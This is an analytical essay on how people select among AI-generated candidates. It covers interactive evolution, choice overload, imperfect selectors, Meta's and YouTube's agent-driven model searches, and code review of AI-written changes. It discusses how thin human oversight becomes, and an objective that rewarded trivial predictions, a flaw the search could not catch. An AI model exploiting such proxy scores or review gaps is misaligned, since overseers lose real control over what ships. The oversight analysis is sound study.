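People who vote only on the variant that an automatic score ranks first have nothing to compare it with. When they choose among several candidates, the number they can compare becomes another limit. Researchers have dealt with this limit for decades in interactive evolutionary computation. Evolutionary computation searches by keeping the better candidates in a batch, combining and altering them, and repeating the process with the results. A formula normally scores the candidates, but in the interactive version a person does.

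### Twenty pictures at a time

The method goes back to the "biomorphs" that Richard Dawkins made in 1986, insect-like drawings that he bred by choosing the ones he liked and letting a program mutate them. Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, surveyed about 250 later papers on subjects from computer art to fitting hearing aids. In one art program, the user picks the images she prefers from a set of 20 and gets 20 new ones bred from them. In another, the user rates ten short films in each round. The screen limits how many pictures a person can compare at once, and memory limits how many sounds or films, because they play one after another. Takagi puts the usual maximum at 10 or 20 rounds because people get tired, but he bases this figure on common practice, not a fatigue experiment.

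Twenty rounds of 20 images make 400 candidates, as many as the shop's manager saw by choosing from eight pipelines a week for fifty weeks. But she can judge an image at a glance, whereas she has to read many of a pipeline's replies to judge it.

People's judgements also drift during a session, but Takagi cites simulations, based on measurements of this drift, in which it had little effect on the search. He adds that the search doesn't have to hit an exact target, because results the user can't tell apart are equally good to her. This makes it easier to search for pictures, but it is worrying for pipelines, because two pipelines may look the same to the manager and treat customers quite differently. Her choices then do nothing to keep the search from moving from one to the other.

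In one experiment in the survey, people had to light a computer-generated figure so that it gave a particular impression, either by setting three lights by hand or by picking from lighting schemes that the program bred. Picking helped people with little or no experience of lighting design but didn't significantly help experienced designers, who knew what they wanted and could produce it quickly by hand. This suggests that the shop's manager will probably do better by choosing from examples if all she can say is that some replies feel unkind. But if she can state a rule, such as that no customer should have to send a photograph before getting an answer, she should write it down.

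### Ways to spare the user

Many remedies for fatigue reduce what the user must look at. *Paired Comparisons-based Interactive Differential Evolution* (2009) shows two designs at a time instead of the whole batch. In Quiroz, Louis and colleagues' *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets*, the user picks the best design from a small part of a large batch once every few rounds, and the program breeds and discards designs on its own in between. This method cut the number of evaluations to about a tenth of what a standard system with small batches needs.

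Other remedies give the user a better starting point. *Deep Interactive Evolution* (2018) describes systems that begin with good designs or let people continue from designs that others have bred. It also proposes restricting the search to one class of images, such as faces or shoes, in the hope that users will need less time to explore it. These approaches save the user work because somebody else has already made some of the choices, but this also means that a manager who starts from last year's best pipelines inherits whatever her predecessor overlooked.

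Predicting the user's ratings saves them the most work. Kamalian, Yeh and colleagues (2006), in *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, used a predictor to estimate a person's scores for designs of a tiny mechanical resonator. Prediction was already the most popular interface topic in Takagi's survey, with 16 papers. Takagi presents the whole method as an alternative to modelling people's preferences, which he considers hard to do perfectly, but user fatigue led researchers to model them anyway.

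*Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023) describes the drawbacks of an earlier system in which a model of the designer's taste chose designs in the rounds between her own selections. The program updated the model after each of her selections. She had less to do, but her choices no longer took effect immediately. The model could also infer too much or too little from her latest selections.

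### Jams, chocolates and pipelines

Fatigue builds up over many rounds, but a single list might also be too long. In the best-known experiment (Iyengar and Lepper, 2000), shoppers at an expensive grocery store passed a tasting table with either 6 or 24 exotic jams and received a discount coupon if they stopped. Collins reports in *Not the jam study again* that 60% of passers-by stopped at the larger display and 40% at the smaller one. But only 3% of those who stopped at the larger display bought a jam, compared with about 30% at the smaller one. So roughly 2 of every 100 people who passed the larger display bought a jam, compared with 12 of every 100 who passed the smaller one.

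Iyengar and Lepper also had people choose from 6 or 30 chocolates. Those with 30 enjoyed choosing more but found it harder, and they were less satisfied with the chocolate they picked (5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3). Participants could then take either money or a box of chocolates as payment, and 12% of those who had chosen from 30 took the chocolates, compared with 48% of those who had chosen from 6.

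The effect has proved unreliable. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined data from 63 experimental conditions and 5,036 participants. The short lists averaged 7 options and the long ones 34. The average effect of a longer list was almost zero, although results varied widely between studies. Scheibehenne had repeated the jam study in a German supermarket and found no harm from the larger choice. Attempts to reproduce the effect with chocolates and jelly beans also failed.

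An average of zero could still hide real effects in opposite directions. *Choice overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) analysed 99 observations from 7,202 people and found that overload is more likely when the decision is difficult, the set of options is complex, people are unsure what they prefer, or they mainly want to get the choice over with. Once these conditions were taken into account, longer lists did have a significant harmful effect overall. Scheibehenne and colleagues had similarly noted that overload seems to require unfamiliar options, no prior preference and no obviously best option.

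A shortlist of pipelines meets these conditions better than a shelf of jam does. The manager has seen none of the candidates before and is unlikely to have a settled view on how strict a checker should be. Drexler's Pareto filter makes the choice harder because it leaves only options that involve a trade-off. If she has a shop to run, she will also want to finish quickly. But choosing is part of her job, so she can't walk away as the shoppers did.

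These studies mostly measured whether people chose anything, how satisfied they were and whether they regretted it. None of these measures shows how well people chose, and choosing well hardly has a meaning for jam. The most important finding for the shop is probably that people put off choosing, because the default then determines what happens. If the old pipeline keeps running until the manager decides, the shop misses an improvement when an overlong list makes her put off the choice. If the search's top-ranked candidate goes live unless she objects by Friday, the shop ends up with whichever pipeline scored highest on the metric, without her having chosen it.

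Adding candidate pipelines to a list takes almost no effort, and the same is true of adding products to an online shop's recommendations. UCLA Anderson Review, reporting on a 2024 study of recommender systems by Long and colleagues, relays the advice that retailers test how many products to recommend before showing more. A shop could run a similar test with its manager by giving her lists of different lengths that include pipelines with known faults and counting how often she picks a faulty one.

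### Sixteen candidates, ten minutes a comparison

Comparing pipelines takes time, even for a manager who never feels overloaded. Suppose she compares 16 candidates two at a time. In a knockout, the loser of each pair drops out, so she needs 15 comparisons to eliminate all but one. Comparing every pair takes 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 comparisons. At 10 minutes per comparison, the knockout takes two and a half hours and comparing every pair takes 20 hours.

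The best of the 16 pipelines has to win four rounds. If she prefers the better of two pipelines 75% of the time, the probability that it wins all four is 0.75⁴ = 0.32. If she takes three votes on each pair and goes with the majority, the better pipeline wins a pair with probability 0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.84, and the best candidate wins the knockout with probability 0.51. The table shows how these figures change with the length of the list.

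| Candidates | Knockout, hours | Chance that the best one wins | Knockout with three votes, hours | Chance that the best one wins | Every pair once, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 0.42 | 3.5 | 0.60 | 4.7 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 0.32 | 7.5 | 0.51 | 20 |
| 64 | 10.5 | 0.18 | 31.5 | 0.36 | 336 |
| 1,024 | 170.5 | 0.06 | 511.5 | 0.18 | 87,296 |

She can cut the 7.5 hours for 16 candidates to about six by skipping the third vote when the first two agree. Comparing every pair once takes longer and still doesn't reliably identify the best candidate. On average, the best candidate wins 11.25 of its 15 comparisons and the second-best wins 10.75, a difference that chance could easily reverse.

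The 75% figure has some basis in the earlier model. When approval is quality plus appeal and the two vary equally, the manager prefers the better of two randomly chosen pipelines exactly 75% of the time. But repeated votes don't correct for appeal, because it belongs to the pipeline and stays the same from one comparison to the next. A manager who is misled by a friendly tone will be misled in all three votes. The improvement from 0.32 to 0.51 requires her mistakes to be independent, as they might be if she misread something or looked at unrepresentative examples. Three people voting once each would help more than one person voting three times, provided the same things don't mislead them all.

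Failing to pick the best candidate isn't always a serious loss. A fixed accuracy of 75% applies equally to near-ties and gross mismatches, but a real manager would do better than that when one pipeline is terrible. In the quality-and-appeal model, the manager's favourite of 16 pipelines still brings about 70% of the quality gain that a perfect judge would get.

Ten minutes may also be too short, since she could perhaps read only ten replies from each pipeline in that time. If one pipeline wears out one customer in twenty, there is a 60% chance that none of its ten replies shows it. Reading 60 replies from each would cut that chance to about 5%, but at the same speed the comparison would take an hour, and the simple knockout would take 15 hours.

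### Twenty-eight answers and a learned preference

One way to reduce the number of comparisons is to learn the manager's preference from a few of them and use it to make the remaining choices. Kulbach, Philipp and Thoma did this in 2020 for systems that build machine-learning models automatically, by learning a personal mixture of standard error measures. *Interactive Hyperparameter Optimization in Multi-Objective Problems via Preference Learning* (Giovanelli, Tornede and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to a harder problem of tuning hyperparameters, the settings that govern how a model learns, such as its size or learning rate.

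Their test case was a learning program that trades accuracy against energy use. Each run produces a set of models, ranging from inaccurate ones that use little energy to accurate ones that use a lot. The models that would pass Drexler's Pareto filter form a Pareto front, so a tuner that tries different hyperparameters has to score whole fronts. Standard measures include the area a front covers, how widely it spreads, and how evenly its models lie along it. Users often don't know which measure matches what they want, but they may recognize a good front on a chart.

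The method has three steps:

1. The program runs with some randomly chosen settings, which yields a number of different fronts.
2. The user looks at pairs of fronts and marks the one she prefers. The system describes each front P as a list of numbers f(P), the accuracy and energy use of its models in order. It then looks for weights w such that w · f(P₁) is greater than w · f(P₂) whenever she preferred P₁ to P₂, allowing a few exceptions if no weights fit all her answers.
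3. An ordinary tuner searches for the settings whose front has the highest value of w · f(P).

Giovanelli and colleagues used simulated users, each of whom answered according to one of the standard measures, which was hidden from the system. They used 28 answers, enough to compare every pair among eight fronts, and the tuner then tried 30 settings on each of 32 datasets. When the answers were based on the area covered, the learned score led to an average of 0.76, where 1 is perfect. A tuner that had the right measure from the start reached 0.77, and one that optimized spread or evenness reached 0.52. When the answers were based on spread, the figures were 0.61 with the learned score, 0.65 with the right measure, and between 0.19 and 0.23 with a wrong one. Using 140 answers was no better than using 28.

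For a search this small, learning a score saves little, because the simulated users made 28 comparisons and a knockout among 30 fronts would take 29. But users answer before the search starts, so the learned score can steer the tuner while it runs, and the number of comparisons doesn't grow with the search. A knockout among 1,000 fronts would take 999 comparisons, while learning the score would still take 28.

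In exchange, the user no longer judges most of what the search finds. She still picks a model from the final front, but the score determines which front that is, and the score is based on her opinion of eight random early examples. Giovanelli and colleagues acknowledge that these examples may not cover the range of possible fronts, and that the score may then generalize badly. The tuner makes this worse. A weighted sum always rises in some direction, so the fronts that score highest tend to lie at the edge of what the program can produce, where random examples are rare. Asking the user again late in the search, about the fronts that score highest by then, would help.

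The results also come from users who never tired, hesitated or contradicted themselves. Giovanelli and colleagues say the method is limited in practice to two objectives, because people would find it hard to compare fronts with more dimensions. The shop cares about at least cost, speed, accuracy and how customers feel afterwards, and a score learned from charts of cost and speed would leave out the last two.

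The reward models behind RLHF and Arena's AutoEvals now use the same arrangement on a much larger scale. Because so many people contribute, the learned score no longer represents any one person's taste, and the person responsible for a release may not have answered any of the questions it was learned from.

### When another candidate makes the choice worse

A longer list of candidates can lead to a worse choice if the manager's judgment is good but imperfect, even apart from the extra time it takes to compare them. Abdolmaleki, Jasin and Wang (2026) prove this in *Designing Agentic AI Workflow Portfolios under Imperfect Selection and Compute Cost*, which studies companies that run several pipelines on the same request and have a selector choose one of the answers. The selector could be a person or a program, but in the experiments it was always an AI model.

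In their main model, the selector is λ times as likely to choose any given right answer as any given wrong one. If a fraction p of the answers is right, it chooses a right one with probability

h(p) = λp / (1 + (λ − 1)p).

When λ = 1, the selector picks at random. When λ = 3, it chooses correctly between one right and one wrong answer 75% of the time, as the manager does in the knockout. Adding a second wrong answer lowers the chance of a correct choice to 60%, while adding a second right answer instead raises it to 86%.

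Suppose pipeline A handles 60 out of 100 e-mails correctly, and the shop considers adding pipeline B, which handles 40 correctly. With λ = 3, the outcome depends on how many e-mails both pipelines handle correctly.

| E-mails that only A gets right | E-mails that only B gets right | Both right | Right after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 65 |
| 30 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| 20 | 0 | 40 | 55 |

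B helps in the first case, makes no difference in the second and does harm in the third. In general, a second pipeline helps if λ times the number of e-mails that only it gets right exceeds the number that only the first gets right. With a weaker selector, the second pipeline has to get more e-mails right that the first gets wrong.

Selector quality also limits what any number of pipelines can achieve. If the best single pipeline has accuracy a, no combination can have an average accuracy above h(a). For λ = 3, the gain is at most 27 percentage points, however well the pipelines complement each other and even if running them costs nothing.

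Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested their approach on customer-service conversations in which a system has to choose among 96 ways to route a request. Their selector, a small language model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct), had an estimated λ of 2.98. They started with 18 simple pipelines, then used an automatic search to design more for requests that the existing ones handled badly. The table gives the results on 800 new conversations.

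| Answers shown to the selector | At least one answer right | Random pick right | Selector's pick right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from the best original pipeline | 43.6% | 43.6% | 43.6% |
| 6, from the original pipelines | 59.5% | 40.5% | 46.8% |
| 4, including two from a new pipeline | 58.3% | 45.7% | 50.3% |

The list of four did better than the list of six because it had fewer wrong answers, even though it was slightly less likely to contain a right one. With 800 conversations, each of the selector's percentages has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the order of the results is more reliable than the exact gaps between them. On a set of general-knowledge questions, improving the candidates mattered even more. Accuracy rose from 30.3% for the best original pipeline to 54.9% for a single run of a new one, and giving the selector a second run to choose from added only 0.4 points.

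Adding the new pipelines may also have made the selector's task harder. Its estimated λ on the customer-service data fell from 2.98 to 2.52, which means it picked the right answer from a pair 71.6% of the time instead of 74.9%. The margins of error overlap, so the difference could be chance. But an automatic search that produces better answers may well also produce more convincing wrong ones.

The shop's manager knows her customers and might tell good replies from bad ones far more reliably than Qwen. But Qwen judged each list in up to six orders, and the answer it picked most often won. Few people would do that for every list. A person's attention also declines as the list gets longer, whereas the model uses the same λ for any number of answers. If reading six reports instead of two halved the manager's λ from 3 to 1.5, her chance of choosing well from a list in which half the candidates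 are good would drop from 75% to 60%.

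## Meta's search over 1,097 ranking-model changes

Engineers at Meta avoided comparing long lists by having software make nearly all the choices. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes a campaign in which AI agents tried 1,097 changes to one of the company's ranking models in 31 days, and an automatic test accepted 325 of them. (MLE stands for machine-learning engineer.) People defined the score beforehand, occasionally steered the search, and judged one finished model at the end.

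The model, called Nullstate, ranks the search suggestions that appear when someone taps an empty search bar. It is part of a system that handles over a billion requests a day. For each suggestion, it predicts whether the person will click and whether they will then interact with the content they find.

### One round of the search

In each round, the language model Claude Opus 4.8 first searches Meta's code and published research for ideas. A second call to the model picks seven changes to try, and seven more calls write the code, with one coherent change per candidate. Meta then trains all the candidates in parallel, on 64 graphics processors each, along with a "variance probe" that measures how much scores vary when nothing new has been added. A typical run took about three and a half hours. The number of candidates varied, averaging just over eight per round across 131 rounds.

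The score combines two prediction errors, one for clicks and one for the later actions, which Li and colleagues call downstream engagement. Both measure how far the predicted probabilities were from what people did, so lower is better:

score = 0.3 × click error + 0.7 × downstream error

A candidate passes if it beats the probe from its own round by at least 0.0005, and later rounds can build on candidates that pass. Failed ideas go on a list headed "What Didn't Work", which the language model reads before it proposes anything else.

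Over the campaign, the score fell from 0.6611 to 0.6388, or about 3.4%. Meta then ran a live A/B test for more than a week, in which the new ranker raised the number of searches by 0.23% over the old one, with a margin of error of 0.15 points. Downstream engagement moved in the right direction, but Li and colleagues give no figure. A rise in searches could mean that people found the suggestions useful, or that they needed more attempts to find what they wanted. The downstream result slightly favours the first explanation.

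### How many of the 325 were lucky

Training the same model twice gives slightly different scores, so a useless change can pass by luck. Li and colleagues set the threshold at the average difference between past probe runs. If that means the average size of the difference between two identical runs, and the differences are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the threshold is √(2/π) × s, or about 0.80s. A useless change would then beat its probe by at least that much about 21% of the time. If all 1,097 changes had been useless, about 233 would have passed.

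The search actually accepted 325 changes, so it clearly found some improvements, but many of the accepted changes may have done nothing. Li and colleagues treat the 325 acceptances only as search decisions, and they report that some steps kept in the final model made the score worse. In one case, the agent removed a change it had accepted 18 experiments earlier. A threshold of about 0.0012 would have let through only one useless change in 40, and the ten largest contributions listed in the paper are all at least that big. However, that threshold would also have rejected many small but real gains.

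*AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes how such luck can build up in a similar system at the Chinese company NetEase. When a lucky result becomes the reference for later experiments, the recorded score can only improve, even if the model doesn't. The paper calls this the KEEP ratchet. Meta's search is less exposed to it because every round has a fresh probe, so a lucky score doesn't become the next round's standard. But a useless change that got a lucky score may still stay in the model.

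A person could not easily tell a lucky change from a good one by reading the code, so training the candidate a second time would be a better check. The live test was a similar check on the whole model, and its result makes it unlikely that the total gain was luck.

### What the engineers did

Meta's engineers influenced the search in many ways. The table lists the human actions that Li and colleagues report.

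| Action | Details |
|---|---|
| Designed the loop | Rules for the format of proposals, one change per candidate, parallel training |
| Chose the objective and its weights | Used earlier experiments to see which offline errors went with gains among real users |
| Replaced the first objective | It had rewarded trivial predictions |
| Set the acceptance threshold | Used differences between past probe runs |
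| Seeded ideas | Pointed the agent at content-embedding transformers, for example, when progress stalled |
| Blocked directions | Steered it away from optimizer tuning after eight failures in a row |
| Tightened training limits | Cut a warm-up phase from 300,000 steps to 200,000 so that candidates stayed fit for use |
| Reviewed the accumulated model | Checked offline that the changes made sense together |
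| Ran the live test and the final review | Weighed the gain in searches against slower loading |

These examples come from two versions of the system, and the failures in optimizer tuning occurred in the earlier one. Engineers intervened mid-run without pausing the loop. They edited a file or a setting, and the next round used it. They were therefore humans on the loop, and most of what they did was guidance in Drexler's sense rather than participation.

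Replacing the first objective was probably the most important of these actions. It scored models only on how well they predicted clicks, as measured by AUPRC, which gave too much credit for cases in which people were obviously heading straight for a particular destination. Models got better at these easy predictions, but the improvements didn't reliably carry over to real users. The agent had no way to discover this problem because the search was going well by its own score, so people had to notice it.

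The weights affected every later decision. Suppose a change cuts the downstream error by 0.0010 but raises the click error by 0.0006. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the score improves by 0.00052, which is just enough to pass. With equal weights, it improves by only 0.0002, and the change fails. The final model reflects the heavier weight on downstream error, which fell by 0.0273, while click error fell by 0.0110. The two largest single gains both came from changing how training treated downstream engagement.

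Engineers could also use seeding to put specific content into the model. Li and colleagues mention a dedicated content-embedding transformer among the interesting structural improvements, and also use it as their example of an idea that engineers suggested. By writing a line in a file, engineers can therefore influence the design more than by choosing between finished candidates, as people can by commenting on plans in an open agency.

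### Thirty-five candidates a day

The search produced about 35 candidates a day. Reviewing them all at 20 minutes each would have taken nearly 12 hours a day, including weekends.

The delay from human review would have been a bigger problem than the work itself. Suppose the search had to wait for one engineer who works from nine to five. A round took 5.7 hours on average, and reviewing its eight or so candidates would take her nearly three hours. If she started at nine, she would finish just before noon, and the next results would arrive after she had gone home. At one round per working day, the 131 rounds would have taken about six months instead of one.

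An engineer could have kept up if she had reviewed only the changes that passed, about ten a day, which would have taken three and a half hours to read. Pausing the search for her reviews would still have stretched the campaign to about three months, but the search could also have continued while she read. Meta stored each accepted change separately, so she could have removed one later, although other changes might by then have depended on it. Reviewing every accepted change was therefore possible but would have taken a lot of time, and Meta might reasonably have decided that an engineer's time was better spent on the objective.

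In *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking*, Gao, Sunkara and colleagues (2026), another group at Meta, describe an agent that does pause for human decisions. It works through stages such as forming hypotheses, planning, running experiments and analysing results, and an engineer can approve, ask for modifications or end the session at every boundary between stages. After each round, the agent produces a ranked list of candidates. Gao and colleagues report several times as many completed projects per engineer-week as when engineers did the work themselves, so the checkpoints didn't cancel out the gain from automation.

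They also report that the agent's proposals passed human review much more often than the engineers' own. Reviewers said the statistics were better grounded and the documentation of failed experiments was cleaner. These are good reasons to approve a proposal, but they are partly about how it was written up, so the higher pass rate alone doesn't show that the proposed models were better.

### One model and a slower page

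At the end of the MLE agents campaign, the engineers could accept or refuse a single accumulated model, which supplies at most one bit of selection. The automatic test had already judged 1,097 changes and accepted 29.6% of them, and these decisions carry up to about 960 bits in total. The engineers had earlier chosen the objective, which determined what most of those bits selected for, but they didn't choose among alternative models.

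In the live test, suggestions took longer to appear with the new model. The automatic test had not penalized slower candidates, because its score covered only prediction errors. Li and colleagues write that an agent optimizing purely for quality "does not surface such trade-offs on its own". They don't give the size of the delay. Meta judged that the extra engagement outweighed it and launched the model.

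Reviewing each change might not have caught this slowdown. If 100 changes each made the suggestions 0.1% slower, the model would end up 10.5% slower, yet no single change would have given a reviewer much reason to object. Reviewing the whole model was more likely to reveal the slowdown, and it did so before the full launch. But by then the campaign had used about 360,000 hours of processor time, and rejecting the model would have meant giving up its gain, at least until somebody found the cause of the delay.

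### What a shortlist would have added

Suppose the engineers had instead received three final models: the one with the best score, the one with the best score among models no slower than the old ranker, and one with only the few largest improvements. An engineer who would accept the first model over the old ranker might prefer the second if it kept most of the gain without the delay, but she wouldn't know she had that option if she received only the first.

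Meta could have built some alternatives with few extra resources. Because each accepted change is stored separately, engineers can rebuild the model from any point in the campaign and measure its loading time. They might find that a few changes caused most of the delay. The best model also appeared well before the campaign ended, so Meta could have used some of the later processor time for a second search with a limit on loading time.

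Comparing the three on engagement would be harder. If each model had as many users as the one Meta tested, the gap between two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.15 percentage points, too large to distinguish a gain of 0.23% from one of 0.18%. Cutting the margin to 0.05 points would take about nine times as many users. The shortlist would therefore help mainly where the models differ in something Meta can measure precisely, which probably includes loading time.

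A fixed limit in the automatic test would be simpler than a shortlist if the engineers already knew how much delay they would accept. Zhang and colleagues use such limits at NetEase, where the software rejects any candidate that harms a protected measure, however good its main score is. A shortlist is more useful when people can't say in advance how much delay they would accept for a given gain. Neither method would reveal a harm that nobody measures. Meta's engineers learned about the delay because the company already tracked loading time. If all three models had encouraged pointless searches, the engineers would not have noticed by comparing them.

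NetEase also gives its engineers a real choice among candidates. Its system recorded 1,586 completed evaluations over several months on two feeds in a gaming app. The software packages the promising candidates, engineers decide which of them to test live, and a meeting called Launch Review decides which go to all users. Nine of these reviews documented gains among real users. The choice is manageable because people see only the packaged candidates, and live testing already limits how many can go forward.

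### YouTube's live tests

At YouTube, a language model also makes the choice that NetEase leaves to engineers. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that improve the ranking of recommended videos. One proposes changes and scores them on stored data. The other ranks the candidates once a day, puts the top few into live experiments, and ends those that no longer look promising. Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the measurements at the end. The system runs on the order of 100 experiments a week with no engineer time per experiment. When people do the work, they run one to ten experiments a week and spend one to ten hours on each.

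The candidates therefore reach some of YouTube's users before any engineer has chosen them, and the final review comes too late to protect those users. The second agent's instructions include limits, such as a maximum 1% rise in a certain measure. At NetEase, ordinary software enforces its limits, which is safer than relying on a language model to follow them.

The YouTube agents can also rewrite the reward that the ranking model learns from. In one case, they added a signal for whether a user was actively engaging with the site, and the new reward beat the one engineers had designed. People still choose the business measures they use to judge the final result, but they no longer write everything that connects those measures to the model. Meta's engineers did that work themselves, and they found the fault in the first objective while doing it.

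### Five approvals for one workflow

*CURATE* (Cutler, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype from Oregon State University that is at the other extreme of human involvement. The prototype, also called CURATE, writes scientific workflows, which are chains of programs that process data. The user has to approve the outline, then the source of each program and the flow of data, then the finished code, then its deployment, and finally the results. She can also ask for revisions at each of these five stages. She never chooses among alternative workflows, because CURATE develops one at a time.

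In six experiments, users passed through 30 gates and asked for revisions at five. Some requests supplied facts or requirements that the system lacked, such as the right folder name or the need to split one step into two. None of the five requests came at the gate where the user reads the code. In the sixth experiment, a simulation was supposed to run with 20 different settings, but a fixed number in an existing program would have prevented them from having any effect. The user approved the workflow at four gates with this fault in it. An AI agent noticed the problem after the run and suggested a correction, which the user approved at the fifth gate. More gates therefore don't guarantee that people will find a fault, though one case can't show that the earlier approvals were careless.

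Five approvals for each of Meta's 1,097 candidates would have meant about 177 approvals a day. CURATE's approach suits a scientist who builds a workflow once and then relies on it for months.

### A selection rule found by search

ADAPT, a system for designing gravitational-wave detectors, automates shortlisting. In *ADAPT for Science*, Feng, Ni and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 64 starting designs, adapted from earlier detectors, and asked them for a rule that would pick the best one to develop within a fixed computing budget. The agents tried rules, saw how the chosen designs performed in a physics simulator, and revised the rules.

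Feng and colleagues arrived at a rule that keeps eight of the 64 designs, four for their good scores and four for being as different as possible from those already chosen. It develops each of the eight for three minutes, continues with the best two, then spends the remaining time on one. They fixed this rule before testing it on eight detector layouts that the search had not used. The complete system, which also uses an evolved optimizer, reached an average error of 0.204, compared with 0.452 for the best standard optimizer. Without the evolved rule for choosing a starting design, the error was 0.423.

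Reserving half the places for unusual designs could also keep a person's shortlist from filling up with near-copies. But ADAPT measures difference by a detector's physical settings. Two of the shop's pipelines might have very different settings and still wear customers out in the same way, so the shop would have to compare pipelines by their effects on customers.

If the rule is frozen, people can examine it once before use instead of checking each new selection. An engineer at Meta couldn't read 35 candidates a day, but she could read a page of instructions for building a shortlist and test them on old candidates with known faults. She would have to check again whenever the rule changed, including when it learned from her picks. Feng and colleagues could also judge their rule against a simulator and explicit physical limits, but Meta has no equivalent way to judge whether a search suggestion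 was good for the person who tapped it.

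## Code review at a company that doubled its output

At many software companies, people read every change before it takes effect. This practice would have stretched Meta's month-long search to about six months. A programmer works on a separate copy of the code and opens a pull request, a proposal to add changes to the version everyone shares. Colleagues can read the changes, ask for alterations, and approve or refuse them. After approval, the programmer merges the changes into the shared code. If they cause trouble later, someone can undo them with another pull request, called a revert.

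*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. The study covered 196,212 pull requests and the work of 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then, about 90% of pull requests were labelled as written with AI. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

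Developers took up AI tools at different times, so the researchers could compare each one's output before and after, and control for anything that affected the whole company in a given month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. The main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase by April 2026, which is less than 2.09 because it leaves out company-wide changes. The size of AI's effect is uncertain because nobody assigned the tools at random and productive developers may have used them more, but reviewers had more changes to review either way.

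### Less reading per change

The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, leaving about twice as many pull requests per reviewer.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
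| With human approval but no comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| With an AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may read a change carefully and have nothing to say, so these figures don't show how many changes people approved without a careful reading. But nearly a third of a much larger volume of changes now had no human review. There were about as many unreviewed changes as the company's entire output in early 2025, although people were also reviewing more than twice as many changes as before.

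Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. But in open-source projects, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, perhaps because the tasks were narrower. Limited review may be another reason. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79.0% of merged open-source pull requests made by people working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else.

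*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Changes with traces of AI were typically 8.1 percentage points less likely to have a human review, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may explain it. Human comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of changes. That suggests reviewers paid less attention, although wordier code would also lower the figure.

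### Why a queue can fail suddenly

Twice the work sounds as if it should mean twice the wait, but queues don't behave that way. Suppose changes reach a reviewer at random moments and each takes her s minutes on average. If she is busy a fraction ρ of the time, the average time from a change's arrival to the end of its review is

s / (1 − ρ).

The term 1 − ρ is the fraction of the reviewer's time that is free, which she needs to catch up after a busy spell. If a review takes 30 minutes and she is busy 45% of the time, a change takes 55 minutes on average to get through review, including the wait. If arrivals then rise 2.09-fold, as output per developer did, she is busy 94% of the time and the average rises to 8.4 working hours, about nine times as long. A further rise of about 6% would fill all her time, and the backlog would grow without limit.

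Most of the increase in the average time comes at the end. When reviewers go from 45% to 80% busy, the average rises from 55 minutes to two and a half hours, and going from 80% to 94% adds almost six hours. The result depends heavily on the starting point, and He and colleagues didn't measure how busy the reviewers were.

| Busy before | Busy after a 2.09-fold rise | Average time to clear a change |
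|---|---|---|
| 30% | 63% | 1.9 times as long |
| 40% | 84% | 3.7 times as long |
| 45% | 94% | 9.2 times as long |
| 50% | 105% | Grows without limit |

The formula assumes a single reviewer who never hurries or skips anything, a steady average rate of arrivals, enough time for the queue to settle, and review times that follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. If ten reviewers share one queue, the same rise from 45% to 94% makes the average turnaround only 2.3 times as long, because a change waits only when all ten are busy. But if changes also get larger and take just 10% longer to review, the 94% becomes 103%.

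### The delay the company avoided

The slowest changes at the company took at most about 1.8 times as long as before the increase, compared with about nine times as long in the single-reviewer model. Among changes that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from first commit (the first saved piece of work) to completion before the increase, 114 hours at the peak, and 73 hours in 2026.

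Shared queues may explain some of the difference, but the share of the company's changes that went through this kind of review also fell, from 39% to 21%. That cancelled out most of the growth in volume, so the number of commented changes per reviewer rose by only about 10%. If that took a reviewer from 45% to 50% busy, the formula predicts that changes would take 10% longer, not far from the actual rise of 16% between the first period and 2026. The match could be luck, since the company's times include writing the code and waiting for its author. He and colleagues also conclude from the timings that the company kept pace by routing work around substantive human review, and that the reviews themselves didn't get faster.

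### Four ways to shorten the queue

A company with too much code to review can add reviewers, accept fewer submissions, spend less time on each, or have software review them. Any of these can shorten the wait, but they differ greatly in how much power they leave people to reject code.

Adding reviewers is the best way to preserve that power without reducing output. To keep the load per person constant, the company would have needed 3.1 times as many reviewers instead of 1.5 times. But new reviewers may not know the code well, and if authors choose their reviewers, a larger pool makes it easier to find a lenient one.

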